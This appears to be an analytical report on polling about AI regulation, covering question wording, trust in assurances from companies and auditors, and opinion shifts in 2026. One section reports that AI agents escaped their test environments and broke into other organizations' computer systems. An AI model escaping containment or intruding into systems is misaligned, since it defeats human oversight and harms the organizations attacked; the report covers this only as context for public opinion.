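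The survey for the Future of Life Institute asked people to support or oppose each approach to AI development separately, so they could back conflicting policies. Among people who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development. Since both approaches had at least 52% support, at least 4% of these respondents must have supported both, and probably many more did. Possible reasons include agreement bias and careless answering, though a forced choice would have prevented anyone from picking both.

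That survey also shows how reported results can combine different views. It classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" to AI that far exceeds human abilities. This group included the 30% of adults who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 34% who would accept it once it was confirmed to be controllable and safe. Good evidence of safety might therefore win the support of more than half of the apparent opponents.

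### Weakly held opinions

Many people answer questions about AI policy without having thought about the subject. Rethink Priorities warns of "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because someone asked. In its survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, even though half supported a pause.

When opinions are weak, small differences between questions can have large effects. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of respondents expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in the Monmouth poll two or three months earlier. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of threatening machines. Rethink Priorities also offered more answers between "good" and "harm", so people with mild opinions had less reason to choose the middle answer.

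People answering the same poll question about AI may have different technologies in mind, such as a chatbot or a military robot. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, researchers repeated an earlier poll with 500 American adults and used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of. The respondents had not all been judging the same kind of AI.

Opinions on data centers may be just as unsettled. Navigator Research found that 36% would support one in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Annenberg found much more opposition. People who have never considered the matter may rely heavily on whatever the question mentions, including guardrails.

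The Pew Research Center warns that some people don't take online polls in good faith. The AI Policy Institute recruits from online panels that anyone can join, and it gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Random answers from careless respondents would make a two-way choice look closer than it is, so they are unlikely to have created the institute's large majorities.

### Costs left out of the question

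People may support safeguards more readily when they aren't reminded that safeguards cost money and may delay useful products. The AI Policy Institute claims that its central questions presented regulation together with the counterargument, but only some did, including the three that asked people to support or oppose a single proposal. The questions that offered a choice between standards, a ban and no regulation didn't mention any drawbacks of regulation. People could choose standards that would prevent AI from helping to make bioweapons, but the option of no regulation came without a stated benefit, such as faster medical research. Support for standards, at 78%, would therefore probably have been lower if the question had given both sides.

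An earlier poll by the institute, described by TIME, had a similar imbalance. Respondents chose between moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first and taking a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, but few people would oppose keeping dangerous tools from terrorists.

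Mentioning the drawbacks of restricting AI seems to lower support for restrictions, though apparently not enough to reverse it. America's New Majority Project found that the prospect of China leading in AI could weaken support for restrictions, but only a minority favored rapid development. In the 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favored all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States.

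A question can also present the downsides of each option in a loaded way. *Polling as Propaganda* (ITIF, 2026) criticizes a poll by Blue Rose Research for this. Respondents had to choose between helping American workers, even if it limited tech companies' profits, and giving those companies incentives, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Each option had a stated downside, but few voters mind lower profits for tech companies. ITIF is a think tank that opposes much regulation of technology, but its objection to this question is sound.

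### When campaigners run the poll

An organization that wants a particular result can influence a poll without inventing data, by choosing which questions to ask, how to describe the options and which figures to put in the headline. The AI Policy Institute, in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, describes its core mission as demonstrating that the public "has valid concerns about the future of AI" and wants regulation. That mission doesn't make the answers false, but it is a reason to read the institute's questions closely.

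The institute has published its full wording, so others can find the problems described here. It reports that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This suggests that the institute's sample was not unusual, but YouGov used the same wording, so any bias in the questions would have affected both surveys.

Letting an opponent help write the questions is a better check on their wording. AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) asked Californians about a state bill that would have required AI developers to run safety tests and made them liable for some catastrophic harms. Fifty-nine percent supported it and 20% opposed it. Critics objected to polls like this one, so the institute wrote a new survey with an economist who opposed the bill. According to AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six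 in ten voters still supported the bill. The joint survey covered only one bill in one state, but it is stronger evidence of majority support than eight questions written by the institute alone.

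## Who gives the assurance and whether people believe it

Dreksler and colleagues presented AI-welfare safeguards as a fact about an imagined project. Outside an experiment, assurances come from companies, governments and auditors, and they mostly concern safeguards for human safety. People may never hear an assurance, may not believe it, or may think the safeguards are too weak. Any of these would reduce its effect on support for AI development.

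### From statement to support

An assurance raises support only if people hear it, believe it, think the safeguard works, and conclude that the AI is less dangerous than they had thought. They must also care enough about that danger for that conclusion to affect their support.

Suppose a company announces a new safety test. If 40% of the public hear about it, half of those believe it, and 60% of the believers think the test would catch a dangerous system, the share of the public it reassures is

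0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12

Suppose 40% of people read an announcement about AI safeguards, half of those readers believe it, and 60% of those who believe it raise their support for AI development by one step on a five-point scale. If nobody else changes their view, mean support rises by 0.12. In an experiment where everyone reads the announcement, the rise would be 0.30. If everyone also accepts it as true, as people tend to in an imagined scenario, the rise would be 0.60. A survey experiment could therefore show an effect several times larger than a real announcement would have.

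News coverage affects how many people hear about AI policy. In September 2026, 69% of Americans said they had followed reports that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Specific rules get less attention. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) estimate that only 23% of people in Germany, and 7% of those with no interest in AI, had heard of the European Union's planned AI law in June 2023.

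Even a believable safeguard may not address what worries people most. Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys Americans about business, asked supporters of a pause in AI development what they most wanted companies to deal with during the pause. Twenty-one percent said data privacy and security, 20% said AI safety, including loss of control, and 16% said the accuracy of AI's answers. A perfect test for loss of control would therefore not address most of these people's main concern.

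### How much a source's word is worth

How far an assurance should change someone's mind depends on how likely the source would be to give it if it were false. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has working safeguards. She expects the company to claim it has them 95% of the time if it does, and 80% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, her belief after hearing the claim should be

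(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI company has working safeguards. The company's own claim to have them hardly changes her belief, because she expected to hear it either way. A favorable report from an auditor who would approve working safeguards 90% of the time, and missing ones only 10% of the time, would raise her belief to 90%. If she suspects that the company can replace an auditor it dislikes, she might expect the auditor to approve missing safeguards half the time, and such a report would then raise her belief only to 64%.

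A person who distrusts an AI company might think there is a 50% chance that it has safeguards. If she expects the company to say it has none 5% of the time when it has them and 20% of the time when it doesn't, hearing it say so would lower her estimate to 20%. This is a larger change than the company's assurance would produce. Distrust of the source can thus make bad news change beliefs more than good news does, even for someone with no general negativity bias.

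Most Americans would probably doubt an AI company's assurances. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% thought that when the industry drafts regulations, it aims mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought it aims mainly to protect the public.

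These questions measure general trust rather than belief in a particular claim. A person may distrust a company's chief executive and still believe that the company tests its models, because lying about the tests could be expensive.

A company might hope to earn trust by doing something costly, such as pausing development. Just Capital asked people whether a pause would increase their trust. Among those who said it would make no difference, 43% said they would still distrust AI and 23% said they already trusted it. But people often mispredict their own reactions, so a real pause might persuade more or fewer people than these answers suggest.

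Many people also doubt governments on AI. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration had not taken AI's risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Trust also varies by government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey in 25 countries, in which a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

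### Two polls from September 2026

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five percent said slowing AI development would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. When asked to choose, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important for the United States than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the reverse.

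Public worry about AI companies doesn't show why their assurances fail to reassure people. Some people may never have heard of the companies' safety tests, others may think the companies exaggerate them, and others may believe the companies but still think the tests are inadequate. More publicity would help only with the first group.

Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The result is more convincing because the question mentioned a drawback, whereas people may support standards more readily when they seem to have none. But Quinnipiac did not ask another group about standards that companies write for themselves, so it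 is unclear how much the word "independent" contributed to the support.

Since 86% of the sample supported independent standards and 74% distrusted AI companies' leaders, at least 60% must have done both. Perhaps they see the standards as a substitute for trust, but supporting a requirement doesn't mean they would feel reassured once companies met it. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Those people might accept further development after an evaluation, but the option didn't specify who would carry it out.

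Verasight found 89% support for independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same level of support for making companies publish their own safety-test results. Because support for both is so high, the results can't show which kind of evidence people would find more convincing.

Forced choices are more revealing. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters preferred required review to voluntary review, and 62% chose government-led standards over company-led ones. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found a similar share in favor of government oversight in December 2025, but split it among three options: 26% chose the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president, for a total of 61%. The tech industry was the most popular single choice, with 28%.

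### Auditors and labels

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) described how outside auditors could use private information to check a developer's claims. It gave the usual reason for doubting self-reporting, that developers have an interest in the result. The auditor might be a body with government powers, a government agency or a private group of experts. The paper also counted a company that audits itself and publishes some of the results. News reports could call a system "audited" in any of these cases, but people might find some much more reassuring than others.

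In the White House accord of September 2026, six companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", but CNA reports that the agreement has no stated consequences for a company that doesn't comply. A skeptical reader would want to know who chooses the auditors and whether the public would learn of a bad result.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that companies' internal controls don't automatically produce public trust, and proposes independent certification based on outcomes. It gives reasons for this proposal but doesn't test it. The proposal is also aimed largely at buyers, regulators and investors, who have more reason than the public to study a certificate.

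*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports on interviews about labels for AI systems. Labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular idea, and interviewees had mixed feelings about developers certifying themselves. One interviewee distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance. A label could therefore convince people that one system works without making them want companies to develop more powerful ones.

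None of these three works randomly varied who vouched for a system. An experimenter could show participants the same statement that a system had passed its safety tests, but randomly attribute it to the developer, a regulator, an auditor the developer pays, or an auditor with separate funding. A control group would read no statement. After stating their support, participants would say whether they believed the statement, whether such tests would catch a dangerous system, and how dangerous they thought the system was. If an assurance had little effect on support, these answers would help show whether people disbelieved it, doubted the tests, or still thought the system was dangerous.

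To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 between two sources on the five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.3, each group would need

2 × 1.3² × 2.8² / 0.2² ≈ 660 people

The five groups would need about 3,300 respondents. AI-welfare safeguards would require a separate run because the best source for the assurance may be different. An auditor can check that a switch turns a system off, but there is no agreed test for whether the system suffers, so people might doubt an assurance about suffering no matter who gave it.

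### Who writes the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, randomly varied a closely related factor, who develops AI regulation. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare pairs of proposals with randomly assigned features.

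Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms. It came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare.

People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The preference for government over firms was only about a quarter as large, or 3 points. These gaps understate people's preferences, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, which then couldn't affect the choice. If x is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

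0.57 × (x − (1 − x)) = 0.12

so x is about 0.61. The same calculation gives about 53% for government when one proposal came from government and the other from firms. People cared much more about what the rules were for than about who wrote them.

Random assignment makes these estimates good evidence that the features changed people's choices. But people were choosing between regulations, not saying whether they supported AI development, and writing a rule is different from vouching that a system is safe. People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

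Lundgren and Tallberg also used a correlational analysis to look at who supports AI regulation in general. People who saw AI as riskier were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly associated with support for regulation. The result for firms is surprising if people want regulation mainly because they distrust companies. Perhaps many people who trust some companies still want rules to restrain the others.

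In the experiment, people who saw AI as riskier had a stronger preference for safety proposals. The preference within each group is an experimental result. The difference between the groups is a correlation, because the researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to see AI as risky, so it doesn't show that frightening people would make them favor stricter rules.

### Judging whether a rule is strict enough

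Cremaschi and colleagues used a German telephone survey of 1,506 people aged 14 and over to build a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which answers help predict others and with what probabilities. They estimate that 90% of people wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among those who thought the planned EU law was not strict enough, 92% among those who thought it appropriate, and 73% among those who thought it too strict.

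The survey also asked whether people feared that AI would become uncontrollable. An estimated 29% of those who thought the law was appropriate strongly agreed, compared with 60% of those who thought it was not strict enough. This could be because confidence in a safeguard lowers the perceived risk, or because frightened people consider any rule too weak.

In the network, the arrow runs from fear of AI to opinion of the law. A single survey can't establish that direction, but another result makes it plausible. About 77% of respondents had not heard of the law, yet only 8% answered "don't know" when asked about its strictness. Most were judging a law that was new to them and may have relied on how they already felt about AI. Researchers could test the opposite direction by explaining the law's requirements to a random half of a sample and then measuring fear in both halves.

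### Opinion after the 2026 incidents

In 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from their test environments and broke into other organizations' computer systems. The public learned that safeguards meant to protect people had existed but failed. This news could make people doubt later assurances as well as the safeguards that failed. Simply telling people that there are no safeguards might not have that effect.

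The Reuters/Ipsos series seems to show such an effect. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question first appeared in March. However, the September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

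The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. Each poll would need about 4,100 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point rise. The record high is also weak evidence, because if opinion stayed the same through five polls, the latest would still be the highest about one time in five.

Even a clear rise would not show what caused it. At least one of the incidents happened in July, so the August poll isn't a clean baseline. By September, people had also heard AI companies call for a slowdown and a researcher warn that AI might wipe out humanity.

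Results on other repeated questions are mixed. The March figure for harm in daily life comes from Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), and the figures on military targets come from World Journal's *美國民調：多數選民認為川普政府與國會未認真看待AI風險*.

| Opinion | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
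| Would oppose a data center in their community (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |
| Government should not use AI to choose military targets (Reuters/Ipsos) | 49%, August 2025 | 57%, October 2026 |

Answers to the poll question most closely related to the incidents barely changed. In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and threaten humanity's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025. The October poll included 3,526 registered voters, so it would probably have revealed a large shift. Opposition to local data centers rose, but Claims Journal connects that to higher electricity prices. Concern about AI may already have been too high for the incidents to add much, or it may have risen over the summer and fallen back by October.

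People seem to take the danger of AI hacking seriously. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, The Pulse of NH reported. Without an earlier result for the same question, there is no way to tell whether the incidents raised the 73% figure.

The 39% in September shouldn't be compared with the 57% who called AI bad for society in October, because half the respondents in the September Reuters/Ipsos poll were unsure or didn't answer, while almost everyone in the October poll chose "good" or "bad". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that many people take a middle answer when pollsters offer one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey.

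A survey already under way when news of an incident breaks would provide better evidence. Researchers could compare people who answered in the few days before the news with people who answered the same questions in the few days after. Other events would have less time to change opinion, though researchers would still have to check that the two groups were otherwise similar.
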